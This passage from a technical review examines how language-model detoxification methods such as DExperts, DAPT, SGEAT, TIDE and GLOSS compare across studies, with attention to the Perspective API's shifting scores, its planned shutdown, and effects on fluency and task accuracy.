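| DExperts | 32.41 | 30.82 | 27.15 | 67.01 |

The first three studies measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL. Li and colleagues mention only a slightly larger model from the same family, which for GPT-2 Large would also be GPT-2 XL. Unmodified GPT-2 has nearly the same perplexity in all four columns, so the perplexity of 67.01 can't be due to the scoring model, and the text from DExperts must have been different.

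A likely cause is the order in which nucleus sampling and the expert and anti-expert were applied. Liu and colleagues applied nucleus sampling first to exclude unlikely tokens, which can return if the order is reversed. Li and colleagues report using the same nucleus setting for all methods but do not say when they applied it for DExperts. Their diversity scores fit this explanation. DExperts had a Dist-1 of 0.618, the highest of any method in their table, whereas in 2021 it had matched unmodified GPT-2.

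Not many continuations need to go wrong for this to happen, because the reported figure is an average. If 99% of continuations had a perplexity of 27 and the remaining 1% had one of 4,000, the average would be

$$0.99 \times 27 + 0.01 \times 4000 \approx 67$$

A user would then see gibberish once in a hundred attempts and ordinary text otherwise. This would hardly change the toxicity score, which would also explain why the two groups agree so closely on it. A median would have distinguished this case from a general decline in fluency.

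DAPT's perplexity also rose, from about 31 to 43, and the order of steps can't explain this because DAPT has no helper models. A different training run may have moved the model further from ordinary web text. The studies don't establish whether DAPT or DExperts produces more fluent text. DAPT was slightly better in 2021, DExperts was slightly better on the prompts about men and women, and DAPT was far better in the run by Li and colleagues.

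Low perplexity can also be misleading. Pozzobon and colleagues retrained the helper models on their own selection of the Jigsaw comments, with about 264,000 toxic ones instead of 160,000. DExperts then had a perplexity of 23.11, lower than that of unmodified GPT-2, and its expected maximum toxicity was still 0.21. But Dist-3 fell from 0.84 to 0.66, so the text had become much more repetitive. Surana and colleagues had the same problem in early tests, so they lowered $\alpha$ from 2.0 to 1.5. DExperts' good diversity scores from 2021 evidently depend on the details of its training and settings.

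### Toxic prompts

Liu and colleagues had tested DExperts only on non-toxic prompts, so it was unclear how well the method would work when most of the base model's likely tokens were toxic.

In the run by Li and colleagues, the method performed well on toxic prompts, reducing the toxicity probability from 0.839 to 0.158, compared with 0.445 for GeDi. This 81% reduction was somewhat smaller than the 93% reduction on non-toxic prompts. The toxic prompts were also harsher than in earlier studies, because Li and colleagues had rescored the whole benchmark with the newer classifier and only about 11,700 prompts, roughly half the original number, still counted as toxic.

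Pozzobon and colleagues obtained a similar result with a different kind of prompt. When they prompted with 1,000 toxic comments about politics, Muslims, race, LGBTQ people and Christians, DExperts lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.63 to 0.32. This test favours DExperts, though, because the comments came from the same Jigsaw collection as its training data, and its helper models may have been trained on some of them.

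DAPT's position on toxic prompts is uncertain because the figures from Li and colleagues are inconsistent. Their breakdown by prompt type gives DAPT a toxicity probability of 0.600 on toxic prompts and 0.104 on non-toxic ones, which average 0.352, but their main table gives 0.261 for the same prompts. If the main table is right, the value for toxic prompts should be about 0.418, which would put DAPT slightly ahead of GeDi instead of far behind it. GeDi's perplexity is also inconsistent, at 63.7 and 25.5 in the breakdown but 67.6 overall. DExperts' scores average correctly.

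### The 2026 replication and implicit hate

Surana and colleagues, who were not proposing a new method, repeated the DExperts experiment in 2026. They used the small helper models that Liu and colleagues had released and generated one continuation per prompt. On RealToxicityPrompts, 4.2% of continuations from unmodified GPT-2 had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, compared with none from DExperts. The researchers list a repetition penalty of 1.2 for DExperts but none for unmodified GPT-2, so the penalty may have contributed to the difference.

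A rate of zero sounds much better than the toxicity probability of 0.128 from 2021 or even the later 0.02. But those figures are for the worst of 25 continuations per prompt. If all prompts carry the same risk $r$, a toxicity probability of 0.02 corresponds to

$$1 - (1-r)^{25} = 0.02 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r \approx 0.0008$$

At that risk, a test with 1,000 prompts and one continuation each would produce 0.8 toxic texts on average, and none in about 45% of cases. The 2026 result is therefore compatible with the earlier ones and doesn't necessarily mean that DExperts worked better.

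Even when none of $n$ independent continuations is toxic, the true rate of toxic output could be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 continuations, this upper limit is 0.3%, and at that rate a set of 25 texts would have a 7% chance of including at least one toxic text. Surana and colleagues don't report how many prompts they used, so the limit for their results is unknown.

#### ToxiGen

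Surana and colleagues then tested DExperts on implicit hate, which expresses contempt for a group without insults or slurs. A typical example is a claim that most members of a group are poor because they don't value education. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups, which Hartvigsen and colleagues published in 2022. This time, 1.5% of the continuations scored 0.5 or more.

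That is a small share for a single attempt. With equal risk for every prompt, however, it would mean a 31% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25:

$$1 - 0.985^{25} \approx 0.31$$

Surana and colleagues conclude that DExperts is less robust against implicit hate than against open abuse. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because they report no result for unmodified GPT-2 on the same prompts. DExperts would have prevented nine tenths of the toxic text if GPT-2 alone produced it 15% of the time, but only a quarter if GPT-2 produced it 2% of the time. The continuations could also be up to 30 tokens long instead of 20, which gave the model more room to write something toxic.

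The true rate of hateful text may be higher than 1.5%, because the Perspective API is weak at recognising implicit hate. A politely worded stereotype can score below 0.5 and count as safe. If the API caught only one in three hateful statements and flagged no harmless ones, the true rate would be 4.5%. Toxicity classifiers also tend to flag harmless sentences that mention frequently attacked groups, as Faal and colleagues point out. Nearly every ToxiGen prompt is about such a group, so some of the 1.5% may be false alarms.

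DExperts and the Perspective API probably both miss politely worded hate. Most of the toxic comments in the anti-expert's training data are openly abusive, so it is unlikely to give polite stereotypes a high probability, and subtracting its scores does little to suppress them. Surana and colleagues explain the failures they examined in this way, including prejudice presented as fact, coded language and compliments that imply an insult. They suggest training an anti-expert on ToxiGen. But they identified failures by their Perspective scores, so the 98.5% they counted as safe includes the hateful continuations that the API missed.

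## Rescoring old outputs with later versions of the toxicity classifier

To rescore old outputs, researchers run an earlier study's saved continuations through the current version of the classifier and recalculate the same measures. Because the text is identical, any difference in the results comes from the classifier. Repeating the study with newly generated text would change the random draws, the software, and often the prompts and settings, so a difference could have several causes.

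Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used a later version of the Perspective API to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, the outputs behind a public ranking of 37 language models, and the published outputs of five detoxification methods. They had good reason to expect different scores, because Jigsaw retrains the API. It doesn't publish version numbers, and users can't go back to an earlier version. Jigsaw announces some updates in an online group, but it has warned there that it can't report every one and that scores may change without notice.

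Rescoring can show that the classifier changed, but not which version is right. Determining that would require human judgments of the same texts, which Pozzobon and colleagues didn't collect.

### Half as many toxic prompts

Gehman and colleagues had scored the benchmark's prompts by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored them again in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report this as a 49% drop, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the counts work out to 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

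The scores of the complete sentences changed even more. The share that scored 0.5 or more fell from half to a quarter. The most toxic band, from 0.75 to 1, shrank from 25,000 sentences to 5,228.

The largest individual changes look like corrections. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about developing an "IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The score for a prompt that mentions "consummate bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. These extreme cases don't show that the typical change was an improvement.

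The newer classifier also changes which prompts count as toxic. Many researchers score their continuations with the current classifier but keep the prompt labels from 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues call this incorrect and name Faal and colleagues among those who did it. The current classifier scores thousands of the prompts labeled toxic in 2020 as non-toxic, so a model tested on the old toxic group seems less toxic than it would on prompts that still count as toxic.

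Relabelling the prompts can raise the averages of both groups without changing any continuation's score. Suppose the continuations of two toxic prompts score 0.8 and 0.5, and those of two non-toxic prompts score 0.3 and 0.1, so the averages are 0.65 and 0.2. Relabelling the prompt whose continuation scored 0.5 as non-toxic raises the averages to 0.8 and 0.3.

Davinci, an early GPT-3 model from OpenAI, originally had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.382 on toxic prompts, measured with five continuations per prompt. This fell to 0.357 when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored only the continuations, but rose to 0.403 when they also relabelled the prompts.

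The 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the 2021 comparison are much less affected. Rescoring moved only 0.3% of the benchmark's non-toxic prompts into the toxic category, which would be about 30 in a random sample of 10,000.

### Why a copied score can mislead

In a summary with the same title as the study, Pozzobon (2023) reports that rescoring alone lowered GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.75 to 0.62. A drop of 0.13 would be a respectable result for a detoxification method. A researcher who scores a new method today but copies older scores from a published table can therefore mistake a change in the classifier for an improvement in the method.

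Suppose that the classifier's scores all fall by 30% between 2021 and 2023:

| Method | Score with the 2021 classifier | Score with the 2023 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| New method | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The old method is better in both columns. But the researcher has only its published score of 0.40 to compare with the new method's newly measured score of 0.32, and so concludes that the new method is better.

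Rescoring also changed the rankings in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark that adds models over time and keeps the scores of those already listed. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it in April 2023, about six months after its launch. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place for toxic fraction, the share of all its continuations that count as toxic, because its score on toxic prompts fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Models that HELM had added recently kept their scores. Only 13 models' scores changed, but there were 24 changes of rank, since a model that climbs pushes down those it overtakes.

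The changes in rank make the effect look larger than it is, because many of the models are nearly tied. After rescoring, the models in 17th and 34th place were only 0.018 apart.

### Uniform and uneven changes

If everything is scored on the same day, a uniform fall does no harm to a ranking by expected maximum toxicity. Suppose the new score of every text is $a$ times the old one plus a constant $b$, with $a$ above zero. The most toxic continuation of each prompt is then still the most toxic, and the average over prompts changes in the same way for every method:

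$$\text{EMT}_{\text{new}} = a \cdot \text{EMT}_{\text{old}} + b$$

where EMT is expected maximum toxicity.

A uniform drop in scores can reverse how two methods rank on toxicity probability, because that metric depends on a fixed cut-off. Lowering every score by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6. For example, two methods might each be tested on 100 prompts. With the first, 30 prompts have a highest score of 0.55, and with the second, 20 prompts have a highest score of 0.90. All the other prompts have a highest score of 0.20. The second method has the lower toxicity probability, at 0.20 against 0.30. After every score drops by 0.1, the first method's toxicity probability is zero and the second's is still 0.20, so the order reverses. Expected maximum toxicity favours the first method both before and after the drop.

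The scores changed unevenly, falling almost to zero for the football club example and rising for some obscene prompts. If one method's output contains more of the text that the old classifier wrongly flagged, its scores will fall further than the other methods' scores, which can change the ranking of the methods even by expected maximum toxicity.

### The detoxification methods after rescoring

Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text from the 2021 comparison, which covers DAPT, PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and unmodified GPT-2 Large. They also rescored the output of UDDIA, a 2022 method that corrects for toxicity and social bias during generation. UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although Yang and colleagues had published the higher figure only a few months earlier. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large drop.

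To see whether some methods changed more than others, Pozzobon and colleagues rescaled the scores at each date so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. DExperts had the lowest score and GPT-2 the highest at both dates. In the next table, the published positions come from the original scores. The rescored positions are the published positions plus the changes shown in the researchers' graph, with the changes matched to the methods in the order of the graph's legend.

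| Method | Published expected maximum toxicity | Published position | Rescored position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.314 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| UDDIA | 0.332 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After rescoring, DAPT looked better relative to the other methods and UDDIA looked worse. Pozzobon and colleagues warn that such shifts can change a ranking, but here the order of all six methods stayed the same. The 2021 result that DExperts produced the least toxic text therefore doesn't depend on the classifier version used that year. The rescaling always sets the lowest method to 0 and the highest to 1, so the zero change for DExperts and GPT-2 doesn't show that their original scores were stable.

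Rescoring shrank UDDIA's lead over GeDi by about three quarters. This is probably because Yang and colleagues copied the older methods' scores and used a later version of the classifier only on their own output. UDDIA's published score would then already have included part of the general fall in scores. UDDIA's relative position hardly changed, however, on toxic fraction or toxicity probability.

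That explanation can't apply to DAPT, because Liu and colleagues had scored its text together with the rest. Its relative position improved on all three measures, and most on toxicity probability. *GOODTRIEVER* gives rescored toxicity probabilities of 0.09 for DAPT and 0.25 for GPT-2, a reduction of 64%, compared with 31% in the 2021 results. One possible cause is that many of DAPT's most toxic continuations had scored just above 0.5, so a moderate fall took them below the cut-off. Neither study examined which continuations changed.

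This doubling matters more for practical decisions than the unchanged order. A developer who read the 2021 table would have thought DAPT was a weak method, but it looks fairly strong when the same text is scored two years later.

### What Pozzobon and colleagues recommend

"On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research" (Pozzobon et al., 2023) mainly advises researchers who propose a new method to rescore the saved text of every older method, and to treat the old scores as outdated if the text isn't available. It also recommends that researchers publish their generated text, its scores, their code and the date of scoring, and that companies running a classifier number its versions and tell users about every update.

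A benchmark that keeps growing should have a fixed control set of texts, which its maintainers rescore whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, they should rescore the outputs of all the older models. If they can't, they should mark the old results as outdated or remove them.

Researchers can rescore old outputs only while the classifier is available. Jigsaw will shut down the Perspective API after December 31, 2026. It cites lower demand for this kind of standalone tool as one reason and offers no direct help with switching to another.

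### What remains reproducible after the closure

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the Perspective API. Researchers used the API to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to filter training data in another 29. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the API's closure makes benchmarks based on the API irreproducible. That is true of new measurements, but researchers can still check many of the old calculations.

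The data from the 2023 rescoring are public in Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*, which has separate folders for the DExperts comparison, UDDIA, HELM and RealToxicityPrompts. The accompanying code, *black box api challenges* (2023), recalculates every table and figure in the study from stored scores and needs the API only to rescore text. Researchers can also run the saved continuations from 2021 through a different classifier, which would rank those methods fairly on a new scale.

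After the Perspective API closes, no one will be able to use it to score a new method and add it to the 2021 or 2023 tables, or to check a stored score. The 2020 and 2021 versions are already unavailable because Jigsaw never gave users access to older models.

Between May 22 and August 28, 2026, Hartmann and colleagues collected a last set of scores, rating 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets for toxicity and five related attributes. They recorded the time of each query because there was no version number to record. The release contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets.

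The collection includes 198,231 records from RealToxicityPrompts, about two for each sentence, so the benchmark now has scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. It also includes 440 texts connected with PPLM, but no output from DExperts, GeDi or UDDIA, so it can't show whether the 2023 ranking of the methods still holds with the 2026 classifier. Researchers with access to the API can still find out by rescoring the saved continuations before the end of December.

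Researchers could also use the stored scores to calibrate a replacement, by running a new classifier on the same texts and finding the cut-off at which it flags as many of them as the Perspective API did. The two classifiers would still disagree about individual texts, and those disagreements could favour one detoxification method over another. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the collection only as a fixed reference for historical comparisons. For new evaluations, they prefer human labels, or else calibrated classifiers whose weights are public.

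### Replacement classifiers

Hartmann and colleagues find drawbacks in all the main candidates. Detoxify, which they describe as the most widely used open alternative, has public weights, so researchers can keep using the same version. But its developers at Unitary trained it on comments from three Jigsaw competitions and warn that it tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that follow a written definition of harmful content, so two studies that use different definitions can get different results from the same model.

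Detoxify could also unfairly favor PPLM, GeDi and DExperts over DAPT, because its training data include the Jigsaw comments from which those three methods learned. A guard model with its own definition of toxicity would probably be a more independent test.

Recent detoxification research still draws heavily on older classifiers and measures. Surana and colleagues used the Perspective API for their 2026 replication of DExperts. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) cites both the Perspective API and Detoxify. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports toxicity probability and expected maximum toxicity, as Gehman and colleagues did in 2020. Researchers can compute these measures with any classifier that gives scores from 0 to 1, but the results are comparable only if the classifier is the same.

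Human labels don't depend on a classifier but are hard to collect in large numbers. For *CausalDetox* (2026), annotators independently labelled 60 outputs as toxic or non-toxic. If 20% of a sample that size is toxic, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, which is too wide to separate methods with scores as close as those of GeDi and UDDIA.

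## Comparisons on larger and newer models

The comparisons described so far used versions of GPT-2, apart from a short test of DExperts on GPT-3 Ada, and measured toxicity, fluency and diversity. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022), Wang, Ping and colleagues tested models with up to 530 billion parameters, three times the size of the largest GPT-3. They also checked whether the detoxified models could still answer questions, which the GPT-2 comparisons had not done. Several studies from 2026 cover Llama, Qwen and Gemma models but include few of the older methods.

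### DAPT at five model sizes

Wang and colleagues used models with 126 million, 357 million, 1.3 billion, 8.3 billion and 530 billion parameters. All five were trained on the same collection of English text, so differences in training data can't confound comparisons between sizes. They ran the full RealToxicityPrompts benchmark with the usual 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and scored everything with the Perspective API before May 2022.

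Size made almost no difference to the toxicity of the unmodified models, whose toxicity probability was between 57 and 59% over all prompts. Gehman and colleagues had seen the same with GPT-2 and GPT-3, but those models had different training data. The largest model was slightly more toxic than the others only when it generated text without a prompt, with 3.9% of its texts toxic compared with 1.5 to 2.3% for the others.

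The study measures quality in two ways. Validation perplexity shows how well a model predicts text held out from its training data, so all methods are tested on the same human-written text. Task accuracy is the average score on nine tests of reading, common sense and logic, given without worked examples. Each cell below lists the results for the unmodified model, DAPT and SGEAT, in that order. SGEAT is a variant of DAPT that uses text generated by the model itself.

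| Parameters | Toxicity probability, all prompts (%) | Validation perplexity | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57 / 37 / 30 | 17.76 / 17.97 / 19.55 | 46.7 / 46.0 / 46.3 |
| 357 million | 58 / 43 / 36 | 13.18 / 13.33 / 14.39 | 50.0 / 49.9 / 49.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 59 / 43 / 37 | 10.18 / 10.40 / 11.19 | 54.3 / 54.7 / 54.4 |
| 8.3 billion | 59 / 45 / 38 | 7.86 / 8.12 / 8.91 | 60.0 / 59.1 / 59.1 |
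| 530 billion | 59 / 49 / 43 | 6.27 / 7.32 / 7.86 | 64.6 / 63.4 / 62.6 |

DAPT lowered the toxicity probability by 20 percentage points on the smallest model and by only 10 on the largest. Wang and colleagues conclude that large models take more effort to detoxify. Their result fits the earlier GPT-2 results, in which DAPT reduced toxicity less on the large version in 2021 than on the small version in 2020.

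The trend is less regular than that conclusion suggests. DAPT's result changes by two points between 357 million and 8.3 billion parameters, even though the model grows 23-fold. DAPT is most clearly less effective at 530 billion parameters, where the team also halved the learning rate, so each training step changed the weights less. The lower learning rate probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the training clearly changed the largest model, raising its perplexity by 17%, compared with 3% at 8.3 billion.

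The team then tried more SGEAT training on the largest model. Making five passes through the data instead of three lowered the toxicity probability from 43% to 39%, but task accuracy fell from 62.6% to 58.8%. Doubling the number of documents lowered the toxicity probability to 41% and reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points. For a model of this size, adding text evidently gave a better trade-off between toxicity and accuracy than repeating the same text more times.

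### Training on the model's own filtered text

SGEAT stands for Self-Generation Enabled domain-Adaptive Training. It keeps DAPT's training procedure and replaces the web documents. The best version works as follows:

1. The model writes 100,000 texts without a prompt.
2. The Perspective API picks out the least toxic quarter, and the team cuts each of these texts in half.
3. The model writes four new continuations for each first half, which gives another 100,000 texts.
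4. The team keeps the least toxic 50,000 and trains the model on them for three passes.

SGEAT reduced toxicity more than DAPT at all five model sizes, although DAPT used three times as many documents. SGEAT's self-written documents were no cleaner than DAPT's, with an average toxicity score of 0.03 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.01 for DAPT. But SGEAT also raised perplexity more, by 1.01 at that size compared with 0.22 for DAPT.

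Wang and colleagues think the method works because the training text resembles what the model would write, so training acts directly on the probabilities that matter during generation. In support of this, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity was 5.98 on its own text and 7.93 on the web corpus. Text from another model also works. When they trained the smallest model on text from the 1.3-billion one, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.41, compared with 0.39 when trained on its own text and 0.44 with DAPT. Judging by these rounded figures, it kept more than half of the advantage over DAPT.

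The variety of the training text mattered as much as its low toxicity. When all of it came from the single prompt that produced the least toxic text (average toxicity 0.0004), expected maximum toxicity fell only from 0.57 to 0.53, compared with 0.43 for the full set of prompts. Training on text the model wrote when asked for text that "does not contain" rude language raised the figure to 0.59. Jigsaw's non-toxic comments didn't help either (0.58), much as the non-toxic expert had done little on its own in 2021.

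Ordinary DAPT and SGEAT change every weight in the model. Wang and colleagues also tried adapters, small extra layers inserted into a frozen model, so that training changes only the new layers. They stopped training when toxicity reached about the same level as with the ordinary methods. Adapters brought no real benefit at 1.3 billion parameters, but at 530 billion they reduced the harm to perplexity and task accuracy. At that size, SGEAT with adapters had a perplexity of 7.22, compared with 7.86 for ordinary SGEAT, and a task accuracy of 63.3%, compared with 62.6%. Its toxicity probability was also slightly lower, at 41%.

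### Old and new methods on the same 1.3-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues ran the widest range of methods on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They compared the word filter with DExperts, which neither the 2020 nor the 2021 study had done. They left out GeDi and PPLM, and they consider that PPLM needs far too much computation for large models. For output filtering, they generated up to four continuations and returned the first one that the Perspective API rated as non-toxic, or the least toxic if none passed.

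| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts (%) | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts (%) | Human-rated toxicity | Validation perplexity | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.57 | 90 | 51 | 0.44 | 10.18 | 54.3 |
| Word filter | 0.54 | 86 | 47 | – | infinite | 54.3 |
| DAPT | 0.47 | 79 | 33 | 0.38 | 10.40 | 54.7 |
| Output filtering | 0.45 | 78 | 28 | – | 10.18 | 54.3 |
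| SGEAT | 0.43 | 77 | 26 | 0.36 | 11.19 | 54.4 |
| SGEAT with output filtering | 0.33 | 58 | 11 | – | 11.19 | 54.4 |
| DExperts | 0.31 | 47 | 11 | 0.28 | 19.87 | 46.2 |
| SGEAT with DExperts | 0.27 | 40 | 7 | 0.25 | 20.21 | 44.9 |

The toxicity ranking agrees with the GPT-2 results. The word filter reduced toxicity only slightly, DAPT reduced it more, and DExperts reduced it by far the most of any single method. This time the expert was the DAPT model, and the anti-expert was trained on the 150,000 most toxic web documents instead of on Jigsaw's comments, so DExperts evidently doesn't depend on those comments to work.

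#### The loss of ability with DExperts

DExperts nearly doubled validation perplexity and lowered task accuracy by 8.1 points. On both measures, the detoxified model was worse than an unmodified model a tenth of its size (126 million parameters). Such a loss was not apparent in the 2021 comparison, where output perplexity rose only from 25 to 32.

The average even understates the damage, because the unmodified model was already close to guessing on several of the nine tests. On three tests where it had done clearly better, DExperts brought it down almost to chance:

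| Test | Unmodified (%) | DExperts (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choose the most sensible of four endings | 56.7 | 30.5 | 25 |
| PIQA: choose the better of two ways to do an everyday task | 73.7 | 52.6 | 50 |
| RACE: exam questions about a passage, four options | 40.8 | 25.3 | 25 |

These figures may make DExperts look worse than it is in normal use. Liu and colleagues' version first discards all tokens outside the base model's nucleus. On a fixed text, that step would give some of the actual words zero probability and make perplexity infinite, as happens with the word filter. Wang and colleagues report a finite perplexity of 19.87, so they must have measured it without the cut-off. Without it, unreliable ratios between two tiny probabilities affect the result.

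Multiple-choice tests usually depend on the probability of every word in each answer, so the same problem could explain why scores on them collapsed. On LAMBADA, where the model only has to predict the last word of a passage, accuracy fell much less, from 63.9 to 58.0%. A user who reads text generated with the cut-off may therefore notice less damage than the average suggests. But DExperts without the cut-off cannot replace the original model in tasks that involve scoring answers.

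#### Combining methods

Developers can combine training and decoding-time methods because they act at different stages. Adding SGEAT to DExperts lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.31 to 0.27 but reduced accuracy by another 1.3 points. Combining SGEAT with output filtering is more attractive. On non-toxic prompts it matched DExperts at 11%, with almost no loss of accuracy and a perplexity only one point above the original model's. On toxic prompts DExperts still did better, at 47% against 58%.

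The two parts of this combination strengthen each other. If each continuation of a prompt is toxic with probability $r$, a filter with four draws fails only when all four are toxic, which happens with probability $r^4$. Over 25 filtered continuations, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - r^4)^{25}$$

For a risky prompt with $r = 0.5$, this figure is still 80%. If further training first lowers $r$ to 0.3, the figure drops to 18%, so a moderate reduction in the risk of each draw becomes a large one after filtering.

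Wang and colleagues used the Perspective API both to select continuations for output filtering and to score them, so any toxic text it misses passes the filter and then counts as harmless. Human ratings could have revealed such misses, but they collected none for output filtering. Output filtering leaves perplexity and accuracy unchanged by definition, because it does not alter the model's next-token probabilities.

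#### What human annotators thought

For the human ratings, the team used 19 versions of the models to generate continuations of up to 100 tokens for 300 prompts, a quarter of them toxic. They kept the continuation with the highest Perspective score from each set of 25, and five crowd workers judged it. The human-rated toxicity in the table is the average share of workers who called the text toxic, excluding those who were unsure.

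The workers ranked the methods in the same order as the classifier did, with a correlation of 0.97 across all 19 versions, but they saw somewhat smaller improvements. DExperts lowered the Perspective score by 46% and the human score by 36%. Part of this gap may come from differences in the texts, because the Perspective scores that the paper compares with the human ratings are identical to those from the full benchmark, which used much shorter continuations.

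With 300 prompts, each average human score has a standard error of up to 0.03. The 0.02 difference between DAPT and SGEAT could therefore be due to chance, but the drop from 0.44 to 0.28 with DExperts is too large for that. At 530 billion parameters, DAPT lowered the human score only from 0.42 to 0.40, which is not firm evidence that it helped.

The classifier's errors also matter more when little toxic text remains. For about 34% of the continuations from SGEAT with DExperts that the Perspective API labeled toxic, most of the workers disagreed with the label. The document in the models' training data that the API scored as most toxic, at 0.993, was an advertisement for a house-cleaning service in Hertfordshire.

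### Changing the prompt's vectors on Llama, Qwen and Gemma

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* tests a method called TIDE on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Large. Like PPLM, TIDE moves numbers inside the model in a direction that lowers toxicity. It changes only the vectors that represent the prompt, though, and finds the direction by trial instead of by working backwards through the network. Let $X$ be these vectors and $h(X)$ the toxicity score of the resulting continuation. TIDE adds small random changes $U_i$ of size $\mu$, generates a continuation for each and estimates the gradient as

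$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{h(X + \mu U_i) - h(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

It steps against $g$ and repeats the process until the score falls below 0.5. With $N$ at 8 or 16, two or three rounds were usually enough, even for difficult prompts.

The main test used 1,199 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with three continuations each. The researchers set the temperature to 0.1, so the model nearly always picked its most likely token, which is why all the perplexities are so low. On the newer models, TIDE was compared only with RAD, a 2023 method in which a trained reward model scores possible next tokens, and SASA, which had almost no effect at low temperature. The table uses the RAD setting with the perplexity closest to TIDE's. Each cell gives the values for the unmodified model, RAD and TIDE, except in the last column, which has only RAD and TIDE.

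| Base model | Expected maximum toxicity, Perspective API | Output perplexity | Expected maximum toxicity, Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.572 / 0.194 / 0.184 | 3.54 / 5.19 / 5.21 | 0.127 / 0.123 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.341 / 0.275 / 0.144 | 4.28 / 4.41 / 4.20 | 0.237 / 0.091 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.547 / 0.206 / 0.151 | 3.36 / 4.31 / 4.57 | 0.145 / 0.112 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591 / 0.209 / 0.156 | 4.13 / 5.50 / 5.53 | 0.121 / 0.114 |

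TIDE uses the Perspective API during generation, so it has an advantage when the same API is used for scoring. The share of Qwen and Gemma prompts with a toxic continuation fell to 0.3% or less, but TIDE keeps adjusting the prompt until it reaches this goal. The last column is a fairer test because it uses Detoxify, the open classifier. On Detoxify scores, TIDE is still well ahead on Qwen3 and somewhat ahead on Gemma, but practically level with RAD on Llama 3.1 and GPT-2. A comparison with output filtering would have been useful, since TIDE generates and scores dozens of continuations for a hard prompt. The study did not measure task accuracy.

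The researchers ran DExperts and GeDi only on GPT-2 Large. GeDi lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.591 to 0.297, while DExperts lowered it only to 0.527, reversing the 2021 ranking. The low temperature is a likely cause. If one token is twice as probable as another, a temperature of 0.1 makes it $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as probable. If the software applied the temperature before DExperts discarded unlikely tokens, often only one token would have been left, and DExperts could not have changed the output. GeDi avoids this problem because it reweights the whole vocabulary.

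SASA's results show how much temperature can matter. On GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.1, SASA's strongest setting in the main comparison lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation only from 64% to 62%. At a temperature of 1 and with 25 continuations, the same setting lowered it from 99% to 44%. DExperts wasn't included in the second test, so its poor score is weak evidence of how it performs under the sampling rules Liu and colleagues designed it for.

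### Removing toxic directions from the weights

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, propose GLOSS, which edits the model once and needs no extra computation afterwards. They feed a model 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and record how its internal vectors differ in each layer. From these differences they extract the main directions, keep those that correspond most closely to a list of rude words, and combine them into one small set of perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_r$. They then remove these directions from the output weights $W$ of the feed-forward blocks, which are the parts of each layer that process every token separately:

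$$W_{\text{clean}} = \left(I - \sum_{i=1}^{r} v_i v_i^{\top}\right) W$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Removing 5 to 14 directions was enough, in models with 2,560 to 5,120 dimensions. Removing the same number of random directions hardly changed toxicity, so the effect depends on which directions are removed.

Duan and colleagues tested six base models: Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-J 6B. They used the same 1,199 hard prompts and measured the average Detoxify toxicity score of ten-token continuations. On Llama 3.1, GLOSS lowered this score from 0.427 to 0.245, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.71 to 11.16. On Qwen3 14B, the score fell from 0.469 to 0.214 and perplexity rose from 9.67 to 10.14, but a measure of how closely the output matches a Wikipedia article on the same subject fell by 22%. A measure that drops when a model repeats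 itself fell by only 3%. The study includes no question-answering tests.

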